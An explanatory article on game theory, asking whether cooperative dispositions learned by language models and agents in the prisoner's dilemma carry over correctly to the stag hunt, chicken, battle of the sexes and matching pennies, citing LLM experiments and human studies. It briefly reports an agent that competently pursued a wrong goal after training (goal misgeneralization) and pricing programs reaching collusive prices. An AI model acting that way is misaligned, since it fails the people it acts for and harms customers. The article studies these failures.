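# Do cooperative dispositions learned in one game transfer correctly to others?

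## The games, and what it means for cooperation to transfer correctly

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Since about 1950, researchers have used small games, often with two players and two choices each, to study when people cooperate. More recently, they have used the same games to study learning programs and language models. Much of this work concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted not to. A player who learns to cooperate in this game may develop a cooperative disposition, a lasting tendency to choose actions that benefit the other player. That disposition can be useless or harmful in games with a different structure, such as those between two drivers heading for the same gap, two friends choosing where to meet, or two poker players. A disposition transfers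 when a player carries it from one game to another. The transfer is correct when the player's behaviour in the new game meets a standard stated in advance for that game, which repeating the old action may not do.

### Five games

A payoff matrix lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Four letters stand for a player's possible payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Set at 5, 3, 1 and 0, they give this matrix, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

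| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, and Column faces the same payoffs, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two arrested bank robbers freedom in return for testifying against the other. The cooperative move is to stay silent.

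Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to settle on the equilibrium, but the two colleagues did not.

The stag hunt reorders the payoffs. Two hunters can take a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, hunting stag yields the most if the other hunter does the same and nothing otherwise. Hunting hare yields 3 against a stag hunter but 2 against another hare hunter because, as Brian Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt*, the lone hare hunter has no competition. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) lists three equilibria for the game: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or both choose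 at random with particular odds. In the third, the chance of hunting stag is the one that makes the two choices equally good for the other hunter. If p is the chance that the other hunts stag, stag is the better choice when 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or when p exceeds two thirds. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare.

In chicken, two cars face each other on a street, and each driver can go straight or cooperate by slowing down and steering around the other. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1, so each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Going straight earns 4 rather than 3 against a driver who gives way, and giving way earns 1 rather than 0 against a driver who goes straight.

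*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) sorts these three games into dominance, coordination and anti-coordination. A small change in one payoff can turn one game into another. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the game is a stag hunt when T is between 1 and 3, and a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 3. A player who acts out of habit, without considering T, will miss the change.

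The other two games have no action that is naturally "cooperate". In battle of the sexes, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls by its newer name, Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. Each gets 3 for meeting at their own favourite, 2 for meeting at the other's and 0 for missing each other. Going to the other person's favourite looks considerate, but if both players do it, they miss each other. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the other player's payoffs are the reverse. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In its only equilibrium, both players choose at random with even odds, since an opponent can exploit any other pattern.

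The games so far are played once, but in repeated play the players meet again and can respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish player. Suppose that each round of the prisoner's dilemma is followed by another with probability d, and that the other player cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − d) in expectation. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation does at least as well when d is at least one half.

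This no longer holds when players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so a selfish player defects there. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure future cooperation, so the player defects there too, and the same reasoning (backward induction) applies to every earlier round. People follow this reasoning only partly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites human cooperation rates that typically settle between 10 and 20 per cent in the last round.

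### Fear and greed

A player in the first three games can have two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed, T − R, is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating when the other player cooperates. Fear, P − S, is what a player loses by cooperating instead of defecting when the other player defects. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) stress in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* that both words refer to payoff differences, not emotions.

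| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has both obstacles, the stag hunt only fear, and chicken only greed. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, assign them the same way. (Kitts and colleagues, in an aside, pair the stag hunt and chicken with the wrong obstacles, which their own definitions rule out.)

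The difference matters because a credible promise to cooperate has a different effect in each game. In the stag hunt, it removes the only reason to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, it leaves the greed of 2 unchanged, and in chicken it gives the other driver a reason to go straight. Battle of the sexes and matching pennies have neither obstacle in this sense. In battle of the sexes, the players disagree over which match to make, and in matching pennies they have no joint gain to reach.

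### What an agent may have learned

Suppose an agent has cooperated through a long series of prisoner's dilemmas against tit-for-tat. It may have learned only to pick a particular option, or it may have learned reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate. Or it may have acquired a social preference, so that its reward depends on the other player's payoff as well as its own. If the agent puts a weight w on the other player's payoff, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w to it and defecting is worth 5, so a weight above two thirds overcomes greed. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so a weight above one quarter is enough to overcome fear.

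All of these produce the same record against tit-for-tat, but two changes distinguish them. Against a constant defector, a reciprocator soon stops cooperating, while a fixed-action agent and an agent with w = 1 continue. If T is raised to 7 and the partner always cooperates, the agent with w = 1 should defect, because 7 + 0 is more than 3 + 3, while the reciprocator and the fixed-action agent keep cooperating.

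Knowing the training reward does not settle which of these an agent has learned. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, by training it further on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One version was penalized for defecting on an opponent who had just cooperated, which is a norm of reciprocity. Another was rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, which is a social preference. Yet the model trained on the sum behaved as if it had learned a bare action. It cooperated almost regardless of the opponent's last move or the payoffs, even in a game where each player earns 4 if both "defect" and 1 if both "cooperate".

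Behaviour can be a better clue than the reward to why a model cooperates. Affonso measured how often models cooperated after the opponent had cooperated, after it had defected, and in the last of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after defection; for Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77.5 and 2.8. Both seem to reciprocate, but in the final round Claude still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time and Gemini never did. That suggests Gemini had cooperated to benefit in later rounds, while Claude had cooperated for some other reason, though Affonso allows that Claude may not have applied backward induction. The results date from April 2026 and don't cover later models.

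Even defining cooperation is harder in richer environments. Leibo and colleagues built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. No single move in the game counts as defection, so the researchers classify an agent's whole policy, meaning its full way of choosing moves, as cooperative or defecting by how often the agent fires.

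### Four standards for a correct choice

Suppose two shops each let a software agent set tomorrow's price, once, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the price high is cooperating and undercutting is defecting. If the first shop's agent has good reason to expect the other to keep its price high, should it keep its own price high or undercut?

If correct means the best reply to the other player, the agent should undercut and earn 5 instead of 3. If it means the highest joint payoff, the agent should keep the price high, since the two shops then earn 6 between them instead of 5. A third standard is what the agent's principal, whoever it acts for, wants. An owner who cares about tomorrow's takings wants the agent to undercut, while one who has said not to start a price war wants it to keep the price high. Customers do best when both shops undercut, which is the worst outcome for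 the shops together, so for customers the shops' cooperation is collusion. This is a practical concern, as Affonso points to earlier research in which simple learning programs arrived at collusive prices that nobody had programmed.

The standards also have gaps. A best reply exists only once the other player's behaviour is known or guessed, so in the stag hunt either choice can be right. Joint payoff does not distinguish between the two matches in battle of the sexes, which both total 5, or between any outcomes in matching pennies, which all total 0. Which outcome has the highest joint payoff depends on the size of the individual payoffs as well as their order. With the chicken numbers above, two drivers who give way earn 6 together, and a pair in which only one gives way earns 5. Tennant and colleagues used a chicken game with the same order of payoffs but with R = 2, so mutual giving way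 earns 4 and the one-sided outcome, at 5, has the higher total.

Their experiment also has a less obvious conflict between its scoring and its prompt. They scored models by "moral regret", the gap between the greatest moral reward available and the moral reward the model got. But they asked the model which action would achieve the highest possible score in points, and the test opponent moved at random. Against such an opponent in their prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), defecting earns 2.5 points a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5. A model that cooperated therefore had low moral regret even though it chose the action that earned fewer points.

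*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) studies this kind of conflict by setting the prisoner's dilemma and its many-player counterpart, the public goods game, in morally charged business stories and scoring the morality of the models' choices. Developers face the conflict too. Anthropic states in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants its model to be helpful to the people it works on behalf of "as well as to society". That sentence covers both the shop owner and the customers but doesn't specify whose interests come first, which an experimenter has to decide before seeing the results.

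### Building a fair test

Suppose a model trained to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma then chooses stag 80 per cent of the time in a stag hunt. That figure shows little about transfer unless we know how often the same model chose stag before training. Cooperation rates vary widely even without such training. Of the 25 models Affonso tested, GPT-5 Nano cooperated least, at 1.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 most, at 71.5 per cent. The format also matters. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect when a dilemma is played once. The baseline therefore has to come from the same model in the same new game. Tennant and colleagues tried to get this baseline but couldn't, because the untuned Gemma failed to answer with legal moves. They could compare models trained on different rewards, including a selfish one, but could not measure how much training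 had changed each model's behaviour.

The new game also needs new names for its actions, or an agent can appear to transfer a value when it is only repeating a word. Tennant and colleagues trained with "action1" for cooperating and "action2" for defecting, then tested with "action3" and "action4". When they instead kept the old names and swapped their meanings, the selfishly trained model looked highly moral because it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating. The order of the options can mislead in the same way, so a careful design shuffles both names and order. Affonso drew the action names from six pairs of neutral letters and randomised the order of the options separately.

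Testing an agent against one opponent is rarely enough. Tennant and colleagues chose a random opponent because it shows how an agent responds to varied histories, but an agent can't build trust with it or deter it. In their stag hunt (T = 3, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0), both actions also earn an average of 2 points against this opponent, so neither could count as a mistake by the agent's own payoff. Affonso used fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, as well as self-play (against copies of the same model) and, for 16 of the models, cross-play (against different models). Changing partners can alter the result by itself. Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation produced by repetition drops drastically when co-players vary. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test suite for groups of learning agents, isolates that effect by keeping the environment familiar and introducing individuals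 the agents have never met. A test of transfer between games needs to keep the partners familiar and change the game, because if both change at once, a failure could come from either.

The hardest part is telling whether an agent has carried over the wrong disposition or simply can't play the new game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, it followed just as skilfully, getting past every obstacle while accumulating penalties. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Only in the first failure did the agent use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal. The paper sets three conditions for such a case: the agent behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, its abilities visibly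 carry over, and there is some non-trivial task at which it is now nearly optimal.

The last condition is hard to check in two-action games, because an agent that always picks the same action is perfectly competent at the task of picking that action. A tester therefore needs separate evidence that the agent understands the game, such as whether it can name the best reply to a partner known to hunt hare, or whether a little extra training on the new game quickly fixes its play. If the agent knows that hare is the better reply and hunts stag anyway, the error is more likely to come from its disposition than from a failure to understand the game.

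Experiments with people have the same difficulty. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a shared pot. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) tested people with computerised groupmates, who cannot benefit from contributions, and found that most of the people were confused about the payoffs. A quiz beforehand may not catch this confusion. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a study that had reported misunderstanding at 4 per cent or less. In one of its two experiments, 74 per cent of participants got a further comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz.

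## What theory predicts when a cooperative rule meets a different game

In experiments, it is hard to separate a player's disposition from confusion about the rules. A theorist can avoid this problem by stipulating what a player wants or does and assuming that the player understands the payoffs. Three such players are an unconditional cooperator, who always cooperates; a copier, who plays tit-for-tat; and a sum-maximiser, who picks the action that gives the two players the highest total payoff, which means putting a weight of 1 on the other's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, any two of them cooperate with each other.

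Outside the prisoner's dilemma, the rules need some interpretation. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) points out that not every game has a cooperative action, so it defines tit-for-tat as copying the opponent's last action after any opening move. Here the copier opens by cooperating where the game allows it, and by going to its own favourite concert in battle of the sexes. The unconditional cooperator always goes to the other player's favourite concert in battle of the sexes and always shows the same side of the coin in matching pennies.

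The table gives each player's average payoff per round in long repeated play, ignoring the opening. A stubborn partner always defects, hunts hare, drives straight on or goes to their own favourite concert, depending on the game. In matching pennies, the opponent spots patterns. The benchmark in the last column is the highest average that two players of the same disposition can both get at once or, for other pairings, the most that a player can secure against that opponent.

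| Game | Partner | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Maximise the sum | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Same disposition | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stubborn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Same disposition | 4 | 4 | 4 or 2 | 4 |
| Stag hunt | Stubborn | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | Same disposition | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | Stubborn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | Same disposition | 0 | 0 | Undetermined | 2.5 |
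| Battle of the sexes | Stubborn | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Matching pennies | Spots patterns | −1 | −1 | Undetermined | 0 |

The copier does as well as possible against stubborn partners in every game except chicken. The unconditional cooperator does as well as possible against them in chicken, but badly in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

### Maximising the sum

The sum-maximiser's choices follow from the total payoff of each outcome:

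| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Chicken | 6 | 5 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator gives the two players a total of 6 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector gives them 5 instead of 2. Cooperation is therefore dominant for a player maximizing that total, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. The same holds in chicken, where the totals are 6 instead of 5 and 5 instead of 0.

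In the stag hunt, the sum-maximiser's best choice still depends on what the other hunter will do. If the other hunts hare, hunting stag gives a total of 3 and hunting hare gives 4. If p is the chance that the other hunts stag, stag is better when 8p + 3(1 − p) > 3p + 4(1 − p), or when p exceeds one sixth. A selfish hunter needs p to exceed two thirds. The disposition therefore makes the good outcome much easier to reach, but two sum-maximisers who are each nearly certain that the other will hunt hare will both hunt hare.

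Whether the sum-maximiser makes mistakes depends on whether it is judged by the joint payoff or its own. Against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates and gets 0 in every round while its partner gets 5. This maximises the joint payoff but is the worst available choice for the sum-maximiser itself. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) object to maximising totals because the total does not reflect who makes the sacrifices.

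A player can care less about others than this and still cooperate. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff and find how large α must be for an outcome with the highest total to become a Nash equilibrium. When there is one tempting deviation, this α is the deviator's gain divided by the fall in the total. A defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 and the total falls by 1, so α is 2. A driver who goes straight in chicken gains 1 and the total falls by 1, so α is 1. Adding α times the total leads to the same choices as putting a weight of α/(1 + α) on the other player's payoff. The required weight is therefore again two thirds in the prisoner's dilemma, and one half in chicken.

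An agent with a weight of 0.6 would therefore give way in chicken to a driver who gives way, but would defect on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. It would also cooperate with a defector there, the opposite of reciprocity, because overcoming fear takes a weight of only one quarter. Once the agent adds 0.6 of the other's payoff to its own, the prisoner's dilemma outcomes T, R, S and P are worth 5, 4.8, 3 and 1.6 to it. This is the payoff order of chicken, so a moderate concern for others can make an agent treat the prisoner's dilemma as chicken.

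In battle of the sexes, caring about the total doesn't help players decide where to meet, because both matches total 5. A sum-maximiser goes wherever the other player is more likely to be. Two sum-maximisers who have no idea where the other will go and toss coins will meet half the time and average 1.25 each. Two selfish players do almost as well in the equilibrium where each picks their own favourite three times in five, which gives them 1.2 each. Apt and Schäfer's measure is zero for this game because both matches are already equilibria with the highest possible total, so players who have reached one need no extra motivation to stay there. Because it measures only motivation, it does not help them choose between the two matches.

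Every outcome of matching pennies totals 0, so a sum-maximiser has no reason to randomise, hide a pattern or prefer winning. This indifference appears only when the weight on the opponent's payoff is exactly 1. If a player wins x, the opponent wins −x, so a player with weight w values the result at (1 − w)x. For any w below 1, the player ranks outcomes as a selfish player would, but with smaller stakes. An agent with a weight of 0.95 should therefore defend itself as carefully as a selfish agent, while one with a weight above 1 would try to lose. Tennant and colleagues trained one of their models with a reward equal to the sum of both payoffs, which corresponds to a weight of exactly 1.

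### Copying the other player

A copier that retaliates against a constant defector receives P instead of S. That is 1 instead of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 instead of 0 in the stag hunt, so the copier is right to retaliate in both games. In chicken it is 0 instead of 1, so the copier loses a point in every round it retaliates, and the defector never changes its move.

This drawback is easy to miss because tit-for-tat never falls far behind its opponent in any of the three games. Duersch and colleagues proved that in any symmetric game with two players and two actions, an opponent can never lead a copier by more than the largest payoff gap possible in a single round, which is 3 in chicken. There, an opponent takes the lead by going straight while the copier gives way. The copier then goes straight until the opponent gives way to it, which cancels the lead. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as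 a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) shows that in infinitely repeated games of this kind, a copier forces the two players' long-run average payoffs to be equal.

However, the averages can be equal but low. A copier and a driver who always goes straight both end up averaging 0. The copier could have earned 1 by giving way, though the other driver would then have earned 4. The copier would pass an evaluation based on whether anyone beat it, but not one based on its own payoff.

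The guarantee doesn't cover matching pennies because its two players have different aims. Suppose the copier wins when the coins match. The opponent knows the copier will repeat the opponent's last move, so alternating heads and tails wins every round after the first. If the copier wins when the coins differ, the opponent can win by always showing heads. Being predictable is an advantage in games where players share interests. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) advise an agent in such games to make its intentions as obvious and consistent as possible, but in a fully competitive game they advise it mainly to limit its losses.

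In battle of the sexes, it is also unclear what counts as copying. Suppose Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky, and on the first evening each goes to their favourite. On the second evening each copies where the other went, so Row is at Stravinsky and Column is at Bach. On the third they swap back, and they never meet. If they had started at the same concert, they would have gone there every evening, with one getting 3 and the other 2.

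They could instead copy each other's role, insisting after the other insists and giving way after the other gives way. If both insist on the first evening, they insist forever and still never meet. But if one insists and the other gives way, they swap roles every evening after that, meet each time and average 2.5. Copying roles is natural in battle of the exes, a game that *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes. Its two players earn 3 and 2 if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. The payoff matrix is that of the battle of the sexes with one player's action names swapped. A sum-maximiser or a selfish player should therefore treat the two games as the same, while a player who copies actions by name will behave quite differently in them.

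### When taking turns beats giving way

In chicken, two players can sometimes do better by taking turns giving way than by mutual cooperation, in which both give way every time. If T rises from 4 to 7 while R stays at 3, S at 1 and P at 0, the order of the payoffs is unchanged, so the game is still chicken. Players who take turns each get 7 in one round and 1 in the next, for an average of 4. With mutual cooperation, each gets 3. Taking turns is better whenever T + S is greater than 2R.

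Two unconditional cooperators never start taking turns, so they stay at 3. Two copiers who both open by giving way also stay at 3. If one of them had opened by going straight on, each would have kept copying the other's last move, and they would have alternated forever at an average of 4. In the original chicken game and in the prisoner's dilemma, a single slip can set off the same alternation, but there it averages 2.5, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

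The change in T means that giving way is no longer dominant for sum-maximisers. The total is now 8 when only one driver gives way and 6 when both do, so each wants to do the opposite of the other, but the total is the same whichever one gives way. If they choose independently, in the symmetric equilibrium each gives way four times in five and averages 3.2 a round. A sum-maximiser also has no reason to prefer taking turns to having the same driver give way every time, because both total 8 a round.

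Proportional fairness, the alternative that Xu and colleagues propose, does distinguish them. It adds up the logarithms of the players' payoffs, which ranks outcomes in the same way as multiplying the payoffs. Taking turns scores 4 × 4 = 16, mutual yielding 9 and permanent one-sided yielding 7. These scores have to use long-run payoffs, as Xu and colleagues do in their repeated setting. In a single round, players can't take turns, so mutual yielding ranks highest, with 9 against 7 for one-sided yielding.

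Stark (2010) complains that studies of cooperation mostly exclude games in which one-sided cooperation gives the highest total, and Xu and colleagues themselves list 2R > T + S among the defining conditions of a social dilemma. This matters for transfer because an agent trained only on games that meet this condition has never encountered a situation in which steady mutual cooperation is a mistake.

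People can learn to take turns, though it may take them a long time. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had 24 pairs choose repeatedly between a freeway and a side road. If both took the freeway, each got 0 points. If they split up, the freeway driver got 300 and the other lost 100, an average of 100. Pairs often ended up alternating, but in the example the researchers show in detail, regular turns began only after about 220 of the 300 rounds. Helbing and colleagues conjecture that T + S > 2R generally separates games where people alternate from games where they cooperate at the same time.

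Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, work out how two players could start taking turns without talking. Each randomises until they choose differently in the same round, and from then on each does what the other did last. Any departure sends them back to randomising. In the chicken variant with T = 7 and a 90 per cent chance of another round, each driver goes straight with a probability of about 0.51 in equilibrium, so they first choose differently, on average, in round two. This strategy is an equilibrium in battle of the sexes and in this kind of chicken no matter how little the players care about the future. In a prisoner's dilemma where alternating gives the highest total, it is an equilibrium only if they are patient enough, because the player whose turn it is to cooperate could do better that round by defecting.

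Simulations also suggest that different games favour different rules. Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, let 1,000 simulated pairs learn which of 26 simple strategies to use in each of four games. In battle of the sexes, most pairs settled on alternating. In a chicken game where mutual yielding gave higher payoffs than taking turns, most settled on mutual yielding, sustained by strategies that included tit-for-tat. Browning and Colman (2004), in *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, used a genetic algorithm, which selects and recombines successful strategies over many generations, and also found that the structure of the game determined the kind of reciprocity that emerged. Neither simulation moved a trained player from one game to another, but both give a reason to expect that a rule learned in one game might do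 poorly in the next, since the next game would often have produced a different rule.

### When costly retaliation pays

The claim that retaliation is a mistake in chicken assumes that the other driver will never change. A defender of tit-for-tat can argue that although collisions hurt the retaliating driver at first, the other driver learns from them to give way later.

In the original chicken game, a selfish driver who knows that the opponent is a copier can go straight every time, which earns 4 once and then nothing. Giving way every time earns an expected total of 3/(1 − d), where d is the chance of another round. Alternating between the two earns 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on, for an expected total of (4 + d)/(1 − d²). Giving way every time is at least as good as either alternative when d is at least one half, so a driver who understands the copier and expects the game to go on will give way from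 the start.

The copier loses more points if the other driver has to learn this from experience. In each collision it earns 1 point less than it would by giving way. When the other driver finally gives way, the copier is still going straight and earns 4 that round, then 3 a round once both give way. If it had always given way, it would have earned 1 a round. After ten collisions the copier is therefore 10 points behind, which it recovers by the fifth round after the other driver gives in. It can come out ahead over a long game, but it ends up behind if only three rounds remain or the other driver never gives in.

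Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested this kind of deterrence on learning programs. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Only some could base their choice on their own previous action. Littman and Stone named the deterring player Godfather. It generalises tit-for-tat by offering mutual cooperation and responding to a refusal with whatever holds down the opponent's payoff, even if this lowers its own. They also tried Bully, which picks the fixed action that gives it the highest payoff if the opponent adapts to it. Bully drives straight in chicken and always cooperates in the stag hunt.

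In all three games R was 3 and P was 1. The table gives the average payoffs of the two fixed strategies over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds.

| Game | Godfather, learner with memory | Godfather, learner without memory | Bully, learner with memory | Bully, learner without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.95 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Stag hunt | 2.81 | 1.39 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Chicken | 2.95 | 2.85 | 3.37 | 3.38 |

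Godfather scored close to the 3 points for mutual yielding in chicken, so its retaliation taught the learners to give way, even though retaliating lowered its own score. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, it worked only on the learner with memory, because a learner with no record of its last action can't link the punishment to that action. Littman and Stone were surprised that Godfather succeeded in chicken against the learner without memory. From a preliminary look, they thought this learner would try going straight on, gain briefly, lose points and return to giving way for a few dozen rounds before trying again.

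But the Bully columns weaken the case for tit-for-tat. Against a learner in chicken, an agent that always goes straight earns more than one that retaliates. In the stag hunt, hunting stag every time taught both learners to cooperate, including the one that Godfather failed to teach. Unconditional cooperation was therefore the best tested strategy against a hare hunter who learns, although it earns 0 against one who never switches.

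Work on reputation supports the same prediction. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all the earlier play. If the opponents think there is any chance that this player is committed to its favourite fixed action, a patient enough player can earn nearly what a real commitment would bring. In chicken, such a player can build a reputation for going straight and earn close to 4 a round.

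The result is narrower between two long-lived players. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, shows that it carries over if the favourite commitment holds the other player to the lowest payoff anyone could force on them, and if the committed player is sufficiently more patient than the other. Chicken meets the payoff condition, since going straight on leaves the other driver with 1. The stag hunt does not, because a commitment to hunting stag lets the other hunter get 4. If two equally patient drivers each try to build a reputation for never turning aside, the theorem doesn't predict an advantage for either, and both are worse off from the collisions.

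Retaliation in chicken is therefore defensible against an opponent who adapts, can connect the punishment with its own behaviour, and will keep playing long enough for the copier to recover its losses. It is wasted on an opponent who is truly committed, and it may lead to a long series of collisions with one who hopes to deter the copier in turn.

### Telling the dispositions apart

The dispositions fail in different situations, so a tester can work out what an agent has learned from where it fails. The table below gives the predicted action once the agent has seen enough of a partner to know the partner's behaviour is fixed, with a selfish player included for comparison.

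| Game and partner | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Maximise the sum | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner always defects | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Stag hunt, partner always hunts hare | Stag | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| Chicken, partner always goes straight on | Give way | Straight on | Give way | Give way |
| Chicken with T = 7, partner always gives way | Give way | Give way | Straight on | Straight on |

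No single row identifies the player, but each player has a different pattern across the first three. If a player keeps hunting stag beside a committed hare hunter, that indicates a fixed action, because even a sum-maximiser would switch. If it keeps colliding with a committed driver, that suggests copying. If it cooperates with a constant defector but switches to hare in the stag hunt, that suggests concern for the total. The fourth row is a useful check for an agent that gives way out of habit even when going straight on would be better for the pair.

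*Melting Pot 2.0* includes a test based on repeated chicken. The agent meets a partner committed to either the aggressive or the yielding action. It doesn't know which, and scores well by finding out and doing the opposite. An unconditional cooperator would do well only with aggressive partners. A copier would do badly with both, since it matches its partner's action when it should do the opposite.

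An agent that gives the other player's payoff some weight w, but less than 1, can produce the same pattern as a sum-maximiser in all four rows. A tester can estimate w by pairing the agent with a constant cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping R at 3 and S at 0, and raising T step by step. The agent should switch to defecting when T passes 3 + 3w, which is 4.8 for a weight of 0.6 and 6 for a weight of 1. Matching pennies is much less useful for estimating w. Good play there is consistent with any weight below 1, so it does not show that an agent is selfish, and a sum-maximiser is indifferent between its moves, so it could play in any way.

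An agent that keeps colliding with a committed driver might be copying the driver or trying to deter it, as a selfish, far-sighted player could. Announcing the last round would help to distinguish the two. Retaliating in that round can't influence later play, so an agent that retaliates to deter should give way and get 1, while a copier will go straight and get 0.

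## Experiments with people who move from one game to another

Researchers can test for transfer by having people play one game and then another, and comparing their choices in the second game with those of people who had different experience beforehand. If the choices differ, something probably carried over, but it is harder to tell what.

### From a coordination game to a dilemma

Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, had students play five rounds of a coordination game and then five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with the same anonymous partner throughout. The coordination game was a "weak-link" game, which resembles a stag hunt with seven levels of effort instead of two. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lower of the two numbers, minus 10 cents times their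 own number. Each player earns $1.30 if both pick 7 and 70 cents if both pick 1, but a player who picks 7 while the partner picks 1 earns only 10 cents.

The players also chose a number from 1 to 7 in the prisoner's dilemma, but there each step up cost the player 10 cents and gave the partner 20, whatever the partner did. Each player earned $2.10 if both picked 7 and $1.50 if both picked 1. If one picked 1 and the other picked 7, the one who picked 1 earned $2.70 and the other earned 90 cents.

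By the second round of the weak-link game, all 24 players were choosing 7. The table shows how many then cooperated fully in the dilemma, compared with a control group that played the dilemma twice.

| Group | Chose 7 in first round | Chose 7 in fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma after weak-link game | 17 of 24 (71%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Control group, first dilemma | 3 of 20 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
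| Control group, second dilemma | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

This is a large effect. In an experiment that Camerer and Knez cite, describing a dilemma in non-economic terms raised first-round cooperation only from 32 to 39 per cent. But much of the larger effect was gone after five rounds. The players knew that the fifth round was the last, so each of the nine who still chose 7 gave up 60 cents with no prospect of a later return. That choice was a mistake judged by their own payoff, though not by the pair's joint payoff.

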